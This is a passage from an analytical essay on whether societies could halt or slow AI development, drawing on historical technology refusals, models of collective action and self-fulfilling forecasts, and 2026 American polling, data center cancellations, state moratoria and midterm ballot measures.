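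A defender of the competition argument might exclude such old cases, citing the economist Robert Heilbroner's view that technical change was much more haphazard before capitalism, when there was less of a market to guide it. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, objects that people who exclude premodern societies on such grounds can make their theory impossible to disprove. It adds that judging societies by their success in competition creates survivorship bias. It also says that states have sometimes fallen to rivals with less technology, as some did to the Sea Peoples at the end of the Bronze Age.

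These cases are good evidence that a large, capable society can leave a useful technology alone for centuries, but much weaker evidence that one could do so today, when a missile can cross an ocean in half an hour and rival governments follow each other's research closely.

### When refusal lasts

AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, has looked for cases in which competition did not lead to a technology's adoption. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. Jeffrey Heninger has studied three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering that would cool the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

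Some of the technologies that societies have refused have very large estimated benefits. Geoengineering might bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, yet scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. Challenge trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. These estimates are very rough. In AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the summary puts the number of lives that challenge trials could have saved at many thousands, while a table puts it between 100,000 and a million.

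AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness of these cases, which is that the gains would have gone largely to the public. An earlier vaccine saves lives everywhere but may not earn its maker much more money, and whoever cools the climate cannot charge everyone who benefits. So the cases show that societies forgo large benefits, but not that companies or governments often resist large benefits of their own. AI Impacts expects the profits from AI to be easier to capture than those from reactors or geoengineering, which is a good reason to expect stronger resistance to a ban.

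Five conditions seem to have helped the longer refusals, and AI meets few of them well.

A technology is easier to refuse when it has little military value. Concorde and cloned children are of little use in a war, and a country can close its power reactors without weakening its army. Japan neglected guns, but only until they mattered for defense again. AI is harder to refuse on this count, because armed forces already use it to find targets, steer drones and break into computers.

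**Visible harm.** Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI Impacts isn't sure whether such events change opinion or mainly supply arguments to people already opposed. Their effect is also hard to predict. After Chernobyl, the public could have demanded safer reactors, but many people decided there should be no reactors at all. AI has done visible harm, though no AI accident so far compares with Chernobyl.

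A ban is easier to enforce when violations are easy to detect. Nobody can build a nuclear power plant in secret. A large data center is also easy to find, but AI Impacts points out that one training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine. Better algorithms make detection harder still, because they let developers train the same model at a smaller site. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues assume, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years. Easy detection isn't essential, though, since the ban on human cloning has held even though a cloned child would look like any other.

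Some of the technologies societies have refused had substitutes. Germany gave up nuclear power but still has electricity, travelers can cross the Atlantic without supersonic jets, and couples can screen their embryos instead of editing them. For most present uses of AI, the substitute is a person or simpler software that does one job. But the case for building more advanced systems is that they would do what people can't, so the more they succeed, the harder they would be to replace.

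Shared professional norms can hold back a technology. Doctors and biologists who cloned a person would lose their jobs and reputations, and few want to try. AI Impacts thinks small scientific communities have unusual power over a technology in its early stages. But professional norms can collapse quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold within two years. AI researchers had no comparable taboo when their field was small, and many have since built careers on making AI more capable.

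On this evidence, a lasting refusal of AI as a whole is much less likely than the refusals of cloning or reactors were. Governments seem more likely to refuse something narrower, such as training runs above a certain size, at least while those still need huge data centers. Even that may not prevent the danger. AI Impacts notes that the danger from most past technologies grew with the number in use, so half as many reactors meant about half the risk, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everybody. Partial refusal also gives little support to the forecast that progress will end, since one capable country that continues is enough to prove it wrong. Nuclear power has been refused only in part, and about thirty countries still run plants.

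### Refusing on purpose

In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed that humanity give up some lines of research. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in the magazine *Wired*, he warned that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves and so get out of control in a way that a bomb can't. He called his remedy relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which preceded the 1972 treaty banning them. He thought these weapons were very hard to invent but easy to copy, so by developing them the United States would have been arming its own enemies.

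In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers but rejected his remedy. He argued that nanotechnology results from a trend toward smaller parts in every industry, so nobody could cancel it as a single project.

Ray Kurzweil told the House science committee that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up practically all technology, which would require a "totalitarian scenario" (*Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). He also warned that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. He thought any country that gave up technological progress would commit "economic suicide".

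These cases support Joy over Kurzweil on whether refusing a technology requires a totalitarian state, as long as the refusal is narrow. Germany closed its reactors through elections and ordinary laws, and democracies banned human cloning without secret police. Neither refusal required giving up much else, since Germans kept nuclear medicine and fertility clinics went on treating patients. But no society in these cases gave up a field as broad as nanotechnology, so Kurzweil may well be right about broad refusals. He supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and wrote that he and Joy disagreed only about how broad a ban should be.

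The evidence on underground work is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons, which Joy took as his model, and then secretly ran an enormous program to develop such weapons. This is the best example for Kurzweil, and AI Impacts cites it as the clearest case of a government doing in secret what others condemn. He Jiankui also kept his work from most of his colleagues. Kurzweil's warning that underground development would be "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" is true almost by definition, but secrecy also makes it harder to find money, staff and patients. After nearly three decades of bans on human cloning, there is no confirmed human clone. A secret program seems to need a state behind it to get far, and several states could afford one for AI.

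None of the modern refusals came close to economic suicide. That warning is more plausible for AI, if AI raises the rate of economic growth itself.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote in 2022 that people who feared AI might kill everyone would rather try to design a perfectly safe superintelligence than consider slowing down, which they considered radical or hopeless. She argued that restraint is common. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about half a million people a year. People also often neglect valuable technologies that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

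She also doubts that restraint requires a world government. People coordinate all the time without treaties, for instance by not wearing Victorian clothes in the street because they would look odd. She criticizes treating every force as either unlimited or worthless, so that a delay that can't last forever counts as no delay.

The cases support Grace's claim that societies can slow a technology. They are much weaker evidence that progress in AI will stop, which she doesn't claim, because many of her examples are delays that ended. In 1974, for example, biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met the next year at Asilomar in California, replaced the moratorium with safety rules, and went on to create the biotechnology industry.

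Grace makes another argument that bears directly on Dafoe's: competition favors technologies that help whoever adopts them, so it gives nobody a reason to build a machine that would destroy its builder. If the people in charge of AI believed that a certain system would probably kill them, she argues, they would face no economic pressure to make it and could abandon the designs. Such a refusal could last without inspectors or treaties. But the builders and the governments behind them would have to agree about the danger before they had seen it, and at present many of them expect to gain more than they lose.

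## How opposition spreads and how a forecast can defeat itself

A refusal of the kind Grace describes could start with a few people and spread to almost everyone, or it could stop with those few. Which will happen is much harder to forecast than the next few years of a technical trend. Thousands of researchers contribute to progress on a measure such as METR's time horizon, so the curve would look about the same if any one of them had left the field. But whether a protest grows can depend on a single person, because people often look at how many others have joined before they decide.

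### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. His main example is riots, but the model also covers strikes, votes and the spread of inventions.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 were replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person would still break the window, but nobody else would join.

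The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as decent citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does.

The example may seem rigged, since real thresholds don't come in a neat row. But something similar happens if they follow a bell curve. Suppose the average threshold is 25 percent of the crowd. The share of a large crowd that ends up rioting then depends on how widely thresholds vary:

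| Standard deviation of thresholds | Share who riot |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 11 | 2% |
| 12 | 4% |
| 12.3 | 100% |

Granovetter puts the jump at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Just above that value, enough people have low thresholds to carry the riot past about 6 percent of the crowd, and from then on each group of newcomers brings in a larger one. Even if everyone knew their own threshold and reported it honestly, an estimate of the standard deviation from a poll of 1,000 people would typically be off by nearly 0.3, so pollsters could easily fail to distinguish a crowd that stays quiet from one in which everybody riots.

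Chance also affects who turns up. If a city's thresholds are spread as evenly as in the first example, and crowds of 100 gather at random, about half of the crowds will produce either no rioters, because nobody present has a threshold of 0, or only one, because nobody present has a threshold of 1.

These results assume that people follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds occasional mistakes, such as joining too early or dropping out. In large groups, these mistakes often made the outcome easier to predict, because somebody eventually joined by mistake and filled the gap in thresholds. At Granovetter's critical point, participation became nearly universal in only a quarter of the simulated crowds of 100 when people made no mistakes. With an average error rate of about 3 percent, it did so in practically all of them within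 25 rounds, and crowds of 1,000 needed only ten. Mistakes can also start a riot in a crowd where nobody was willing to go first, so the outcome of some seemingly hopeless causes becomes unpredictable.

For a whole society, this suggests that the absence of one person won't hold back strong opposition forever. The timing is still hard to forecast because nobody knows when the accident will happen. Even if a protest spreads, it may fail to stop a technology, as the Luddites' protest did.

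AI companies may be in a similar position to the people in the square. Even if every company wanted to pause, they could all carry on at full speed if each would pause only after a rival had. An outsider would naturally conclude that none of them wanted to pause.

### Opinions people keep to themselves

People may also hide what they want. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the one they express in public. People who dislike a government weigh the discomfort of pretending against the risk of speaking out. Those who dislike it most speak out first, which makes it a little safer for the next person to do so.

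This could explain why several revolutions surprised even people with a great deal at stake. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see the revolution in Russia, which began within weeks.

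Once a revolution succeeds, people who had kept quiet describe their grievances, and almost any writer can use these to explain the revolution in a way that makes it look inevitable. Even a popular measure may trigger a revolution. The Shah had given the press more freedom and opened some military trials to the public. Kuran thinks this helped the opposition, because more open criticism let people see how many others shared their anger.

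But Kuran chose revolutions that surprised people, and many governments that look stable really are. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tests his theory with computer simulations, treats such cascades as possible but rare.

Both models affect how to read opinion polls about AI. A poll may find that most people want AI to slow down, but this is weak evidence of whether anyone will act first or how many would follow. Researchers would learn more by asking employees what they would do if a tenth, a quarter or half of their colleagues had already signed a petition or gone on strike, and by comparing anonymous answers with what similar people say under their own names. In a free country, an anonymous poll is probably close to a secret ballot, so Kuran's effect should be fairly small for the general public. It may be larger inside AI companies, where employees who object openly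 could lose their jobs.

People can also pretend to oppose something. Kuran argues that purges often follow revolutions partly because the new rulers fear that many of their supporters privately preferred the old regime. If complaining about AI became the respectable thing to do, some people would complain but happily keep using it, and the opposition would be weaker than it sounded.

### Forecasts that change their subject

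*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumor spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They hurry to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

The rumor comes true only if enough depositors believe it. Suppose the bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $20 million in cash and $90 million in loans, which it can sell quickly only at half their value. If depositors withdraw $30 million or less, the bank can still pay everyone. If they withdraw $40 million, it has to sell $40 million of loans to raise the other $20 million. It then has $50 million of loans left to cover $60 million of deposits, so the rumor has become true.

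Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a false rumor that a bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Whoever started the rumor can then cite the failure as proof. Merton points out that this doesn't happen in astronomy, because predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

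In a footnote, he mentions the opposite case, which he calls the "suicidal prophecy", where people act on a prediction and thereby stop it from coming true. Biggs (2011) notes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that this kind has attracted little attention. A forecast can also fail without defeating itself. Von Foerster's date for infinite population failed, but if Galor is right about why families became smaller, birth rates would have fallen even if nobody had published the equation.

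A forecast of the singularity can influence whether it comes true, because people's beliefs affect how much money and effort they put into looking for the next improvement in computers, and whether governments let them. But beliefs can't change how hard that improvement is to find or what computers are physically able to do.

### The social singularity

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) centers on the idea that forecasts of a singularity might defeat themselves. The August 2026 paper, by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes scenarios in which AI slowly takes over the economy, culture and government while people lose influence with little resistance. Jedlička objects that these scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse. He thinks people would notice this happening and organize, and he describes several mechanisms that could change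 the course of events.

People respond to what they think is happening, so layoffs caused by a company's bad business decision can turn the public against AI if people blame AI for them. This anger becomes politically important once people mobilize. Jedlička imagines that those who lose jobs or autonomy might form a camp of "anti-AI radicals", while people whose income depends on AI might become "AI-loyalists" and mobilize against them. He thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organize than earlier ones because many are highly skilled professionals.

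The outcome of an early conflict may be hard to reverse, which Jedlička calls lock-in. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one railway gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones. Choices about how companies build AI and who may use it could last in the same way. These choices would differ between political systems. He suggests that the European Union's protections for workers might reduce conflict over lost jobs, while China's Communist Party tightly controls both AI and what people say about it.

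His last two mechanisms are psychological. People may become attached to AI companions and defend them. He cites a 2026 experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. But people also tend to resist whatever seems to threaten their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. Children who grow up with an AI caregiver might therefore defend it or rebel against it.

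Jedlička uses these mechanisms to separate two events that most accounts treat as one. The technological singularity is a threshold in the development of AI. The social singularity is a break in social life caused by expecting that threshold, and it could happen before the technological singularity or without it. The term applies only when people's reactions are powerful enough to redirect how AI develops or how societies use and govern it, so protest and delay alone don't qualify. In one possible future, this reaction stops AI before it reaches the threshold, so announcing the singularity helps prevent it. In another, people ignore the warnings and the technological singularity arrives anyway.

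He doesn't predict which will happen. He writes that the timing and character of a strong social response are hard to predict and that its outcome is open. A government might suppress an uprising and delay change for decades. The mechanisms could take years or decades to work, and society could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. He offers his framework as a way to widen the range of futures people consider, not as a complete predictive model.

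This makes the theory hard to test. If nobody has stopped AI by 2040, a defender can say the reaction is still to come. Jedlička's historical examples also support only part of the theory. In his account, printing helped spread the Reformation and probably contributed to the wars that followed, but Europe went on printing. Such cases are good evidence that a powerful technology can cause bitter conflict, but much weaker evidence that the conflict will stop the technology.

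### Belief that AI is inevitable

Jedlička's definition also covers societies that treat the singularity as inevitable, and he accepts that expecting it may lead people to develop AI faster. Merton describes how an expectation can help fulfil itself when two countries believe a war is inevitable. Each arms to defend itself, the other sees the weapons as a threat and responds, and the preparations help cause the war.

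Belief in superintelligence could start a similar race. Suppose joining the race costs a country 10, winning is worth 100, and any country that joins has an even chance of winning if the technology arrives. Joining is worthwhile only if the country thinks the chance of arrival is above 20 percent, since 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. A forecaster who persuades the government to raise its estimate from 10 to 40 percent therefore gives it a reason to join. Once that country starts spending, its rival has a reason to raise its estimate too.

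Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates this kind of pressure to be first. They propose adding a "competition explosion", which they find in Vinge's 1993 essay, to the intelligence explosion and speed explosion that Chalmers described. They also distinguish people who think AI will inevitably transform society, such as Kurzweil, from those who think it probably will, such as Bostrom. Someone who is sure a technology will arrive whatever anyone does has little reason to try to prevent it and a strong reason to want their own side to have it first.

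Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society are largely disputes about the philosophy of history. People disagree about whether a mind can exist without a biological brain, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what path technology follows over the long run. Knowing how today's models work doesn't settle these questions. Fisher and Severini note that many experts accept this about the related dispute over AI's dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, a 2024 Nobel laureate in physics, has said that optimists and pessimists differ in mood rather than technical judgment, and that he is "mildly depressed".

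Fisher and Severini are probably right about claims like Kurzweil's, which rest on a pattern that supposedly goes back to the Big Bang. Their view is less convincing for forecasts of the next few years, because researchers can measure, if imperfectly, how long a task a model completes or how much more efficient algorithms become. But if Fisher and Severini are even partly right, a politician who defers to AI experts also adopts the experts' view of history, including any belief that the outcome is already fixed.

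Belief can also attract investment. Biggs describes an investment bubble as a prophecy that fulfills itself for a while. Early investors get high returns because later investors pay in, and those returns attract more investors. In Boston after the First World War, Charles Ponzi promised a 50 percent return in 45 days from trading postal coupons, but he never tried to carry out the scheme. Spending on AI, by contrast, buys computers and research. If a singularity is technically possible, believing in it could make it happen sooner. If the returns to research are too low, the same belief would lead to a boom and then a crash, which might deter investors for years.

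Whether a forecast leads people to race for superintelligence or refuse to build it probably depends less on the predicted date than on what they expect to happen to the winner. A government that expects superintelligence to make its owner rich and powerful will hurry to build it. If the government is convinced that the system would kill its builders, it has the reason to stop that Grace gives. Public discussion encourages both reactions because, as Jedlička notes, it often presents advanced AI as a route to either abundance or extinction.

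### Telling the two effects apart

In late May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement by Hinton and many other experts that warned of extinction from AI. Fisher and Severini recount that less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited AI developers' warnings when he called for steps toward global governance of AI. The forecast evidently influenced his proposal. But the same statement may have persuaded some investors and military planners that AI was too powerful to leave to others.

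We can't tell from a forecast's accuracy which effect is stronger. Suppose a respected forecaster announces the chance of a singularity by 2040, and the announcement changes that chance. The table uses invented numbers for two cases, one in which the forecast mainly causes alarm and one in which it mainly starts a race.

| Announced chance | Actual chance if people take alarm | Actual chance if people race |
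|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 68% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% | 68% |

A forecast of 50 percent is exactly right in both worlds, even though announcing it makes a singularity less likely in one and more likely in the other. Observers would have to see what happens when the announced forecast changes to tell the two worlds apart.

Biggs recommends testing any self-fulfilling prophecy this way, by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. For AI, the answer might also be that nothing would have changed. Investors may expect rapid progress because they have already seen it, in which case belief and spending rise together without one causing the other.

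Experiments give the clearest evidence. In a 1968 study, psychologists told teachers that certain pupils, actually picked at random, had unusual potential, and later compared their progress with that of their classmates. Researchers could similarly show different AI forecasts to randomly chosen officials and investors, then ask what they would fund or restrict. The effect would probably be weaker in an experiment than in real life. Biggs gives the example of an operation for chest pain that turned out to have no physical benefit. Patients reported more relief when the operation was performed by enthusiastic surgeons who believed in it than other patients later did after sham surgery in a trial.

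A corrected forecast can sometimes serve as a natural experiment. If a widely followed forecaster found an arithmetic mistake and moved a predicted date ten years closer, beliefs would change while the technology stayed the same. A rise in investment would then suggest a self-fulfilling effect, while a rise in restrictions that slowed research would suggest a self-defeating one. Both could happen at once, so the pace of AI progress afterwards would matter more than the number of laws or the amount of money.

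Researchers could also follow many countries over time. They would measure what people expect from AI in one year, then research spending, data center permits and laws two years later, allowing for each country's starting point. The differences between political systems that Jedlička describes would help, but countries watch each other, and a restriction in one may encourage a rival to hurry or to follow its example.

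A study of whether the forecast is defeating itself would have to ask opponents why they object. If enough towns block data centers because of noise or electricity prices, the singularity may never come, but the forecast won't be the reason. Opposition that grows fastest among people who have recently come to expect superintelligence soon would be better evidence of a self-defeating forecast.

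## Whether people are turning away from AI

In April 2026, Gallup asked opponents of data centers why they opposed them, and few of the reasons were closely related to superintelligence. Half mentioned the water, electricity and other resources the centers use. About one in five cited traffic, crowding or better uses for the land, and a similar share cited higher bills and other costs. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI.

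A person can oppose a data center without objecting to AI, or dislike AI and still use it every day. Public opinion, use, obstruction by opponents and restraint by developers are all relevant to whether people are turning away from AI, but in 2026 they have moved in different directions.

### What people say

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The June 2026 survey included 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points. The last column of the table comes from another Pew survey, of 5,119 adults in February, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

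| Year | More concerned | More excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Since then, concern has stayed within two percentage points while use of ChatGPT has more than doubled, so the common claim that dislike and use of AI are rising together isn't quite right. (Pew reworded the ChatGPT question in 2026, so the most recent increase in use is less certain than the earlier ones.) The main exception to this leveling off in concern is adults under 30, among whom it rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026).

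Asking people about the speed of AI development reveals more about what they want to happen than asking whether they are more concerned than excited. In the February survey, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right, and only 2 percent wanted it faster. Forty percent expected AI to harm society over the next twenty years, while 16 percent expected it to do good. These results show very little support for speeding up AI. But someone who wants the same technology ten years later could also say it is advancing too quickly, so the 63 percent figure is weak evidence of how many people would give it up.

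Opinion about data centers has changed much faster than opinion about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that the share of Americans opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in a survey that ended in March to 61 percent in one from June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent over the same period. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, which surveyed more than 3,200 adults, found that about 20 percent supported a local center, compared with a little under half in polls six months earlier.

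The level of opposition to data centers depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In March, Gallup found 71 percent opposed and Annenberg found 49 percent. Gallup's question describes a data center built "to support artificial intelligence" and offers no neutral answer, which may explain part of the gap. Comparisons within one survey are safer, and when Gallup asked about a local nuclear power plant in the same words, 53 percent were opposed. Since 2001, Gallup has never recorded more than 63 percent opposition to a local nuclear plant, which is still below its current figure for a local data center.

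All of this is American opinion, and Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked in 2025. In South Korea, only 16 percent were more concerned than excited. Pew's survey didn't include China, but in a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, so the true figure for China is probably lower, but the gap is too wide for sampling alone to explain.

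### Why people use what they distrust

A loss of interest in AI would probably show up first in how much people use it, and there is no sign of a decline there. About half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. A quarter of adults use them every day, and 38 percent of employed adults use them for work. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users worldwide, twice as many as eight months earlier.

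The explanation is unlikely to be that the users and the critics are different people. The national totals allow for two groups that hardly overlap, since 49 percent and 52 percent add up to barely more than 100. But adults under 50 are twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT (57 percent against 28), and the youngest adults are the most negative about AI. If people under 30 use ChatGPT only as much as everyone under 50 does, at least 12 percent of them must be both users and worried (57 + 55 − 100), and the real overlap is presumably much larger.

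A better explanation is that people judge chatbots by their own experience and AI by its effect on society. Thirty percent of adults say chatbots make them more productive, while 5 percent say they make them less productive. Thirty-one percent expect AI to harm them personally, and 40 percent expect it to harm society. These views are consistent. Suppose a chatbot saves each of ten colleagues four hours a week, but their employer will dismiss one of them if most of the team uses it. All ten might vote to ban chatbots from the office. Without a ban, they all use the chatbot, because anyone who abstains alone gives up the four hours and becomes the most likely to be dismissed.

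Some use is also hardly voluntary. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60 percent of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not the person searching wants them. Employers can also require their staff to use AI. Figures on use therefore overstate enthusiasm, although the quarter of adults who open a chatbot every day must get something out of it.

Customers who disapprove of AI but keep paying for it don't reduce demand, and their money funds the next model just as admirers' money does. To slow AI down, they would have to act together through a town council or legislature, as many of them did in 2026.

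### What local opposition has stopped

Estimates of the value of blocked data center projects differ widely because they measure different things. The highest comes from Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate news site Heatmap. It found that developers canceled at least $260 billion of projects in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports only $64 billion for July through September. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports about $130 billion for the first quarter, but that total includes projects that opponents only delayed.

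The growth in local opposition to data centers is clearer than its overall extent. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that developers canceled two projects because of local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. They canceled more than 20 in the first three months of 2026. Heatmap Pro estimates that roughly $1 trillion of planned investment now faces serious opposition. About half of the projects that met such opposition this year were canceled.

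A local vote against a data center doesn't always stop it. The town of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026).

States have also begun to act. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an order that many newspapers described as a one-year ban on large data centers. Its actual scope is narrower:

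- It applies to data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more.
- It stops one state agency, the Department of Environmental Conservation, from issuing discretionary permits, and only for applications that were still incomplete on the day of the order.
- Towns and counties can go on issuing their own permits.
- Centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

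The pause ends when the state completes a study of the industry's effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline. The order affects at most about 12 gigawatts, the total that data centers and other very large users had asked to connect to the state's grid by May. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that requests for more than 8 of those gigawatts came in 2025. Developers often request connections they never use, so the order will probably delay much less than 12 gigawatts.

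Texas announced a moratorium on August 3, pending a state audit, according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Texas matters more than New York because it is one of the centers of the construction boom. The moratorium evidently didn't stop all construction. In October, developers started a 450-megawatt data center for Microsoft in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest buildings started in the country that month.

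Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026) analyzed thousands of satellite images and found that developers started work on 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July through September, 28 percent less than in the spring. The drop looked like the first effect of the backlash, although the total was still 55 percent higher than a year earlier and October was the second-busiest month on record.

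Cleanview values the data centers that developers started this year at about $1 trillion, including equipment. If opponents prevented another $260 billion, they stopped about a fifth of what developers would otherwise have begun. If McLaren's figure for the third quarter is right and Heatmap Pro's other figures are too high by the same factor, they stopped about a ninth. These shares may be too high, because some of the canceled projects would have failed anyway or will reappear in another county, or too low, because about 40 percent of projects don't disclose their planned investment.

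In February, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due to open in 2026 would open late or never. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists shortages of power and grid equipment among the causes, along with local opposition.

The pauses have not yet had their largest possible effect. Nine states, with 41 percent of planned American capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed a pause or promised one. If all nine paused for a full year, no projects moved elsewhere, and starts were spread across states in proportion to planned capacity, starts would fall from 38 gigawatts over the past twelve months to about 22. That would be a severe cut, but the total would still be slightly above the 19 gigawatts that developers started in the twelve months before that.

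A pause on new data centers would also take years to affect the people who train AI models. Developers in the United States now have 65 gigawatts of data center capacity in operation and 58 under construction. If nobody started another data center, capacity would still grow by almost 90 percent as those under construction opened. The promised pauses wouldn't affect most of that construction, because they apply to projects that haven't broken ground.

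### The November elections

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, more than three quarters of voters backed outright bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings.

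The 40-out-of-41 result came from places where opponents had already organized, about half of them in Ohio, so it doesn't show near-unanimous opposition elsewhere. Many of the measures are also modest. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that several apply only above a threshold, such as 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. One of the strictest passed in Kansas, where voters banned data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the ban lasts ten years, and only another public vote can lift it.

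AI's effect on the larger races is harder to judge. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that they also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, with platforms that included a hard line on data centers. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1 percent called them the most important issue.

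These two results are compatible because people who rate one issue at a time will call many of them major, while people who can pick only one mostly pick the economy. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which voters ranked AI and data centers tenth out of eleven issues. Cato, a think tank that favors light regulation, has a reason to play the issue down, but other organizations conducted the polls it cites. AI may have decided close races, but few people voted because of it.

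Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes a stronger claim, based on its scores of every member of Congress on AI policy. Of the 15 House Republicans who lost, 13 (87 percent) were "boosters". This is weak evidence without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also 87 percent, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans. Newsweek also found that Republicans are on average far more favorable to data centers than Democrats, so any election that goes badly for Republicans will remove many boosters. A fair test would compare Republicans with different records on AI in equally close districts.

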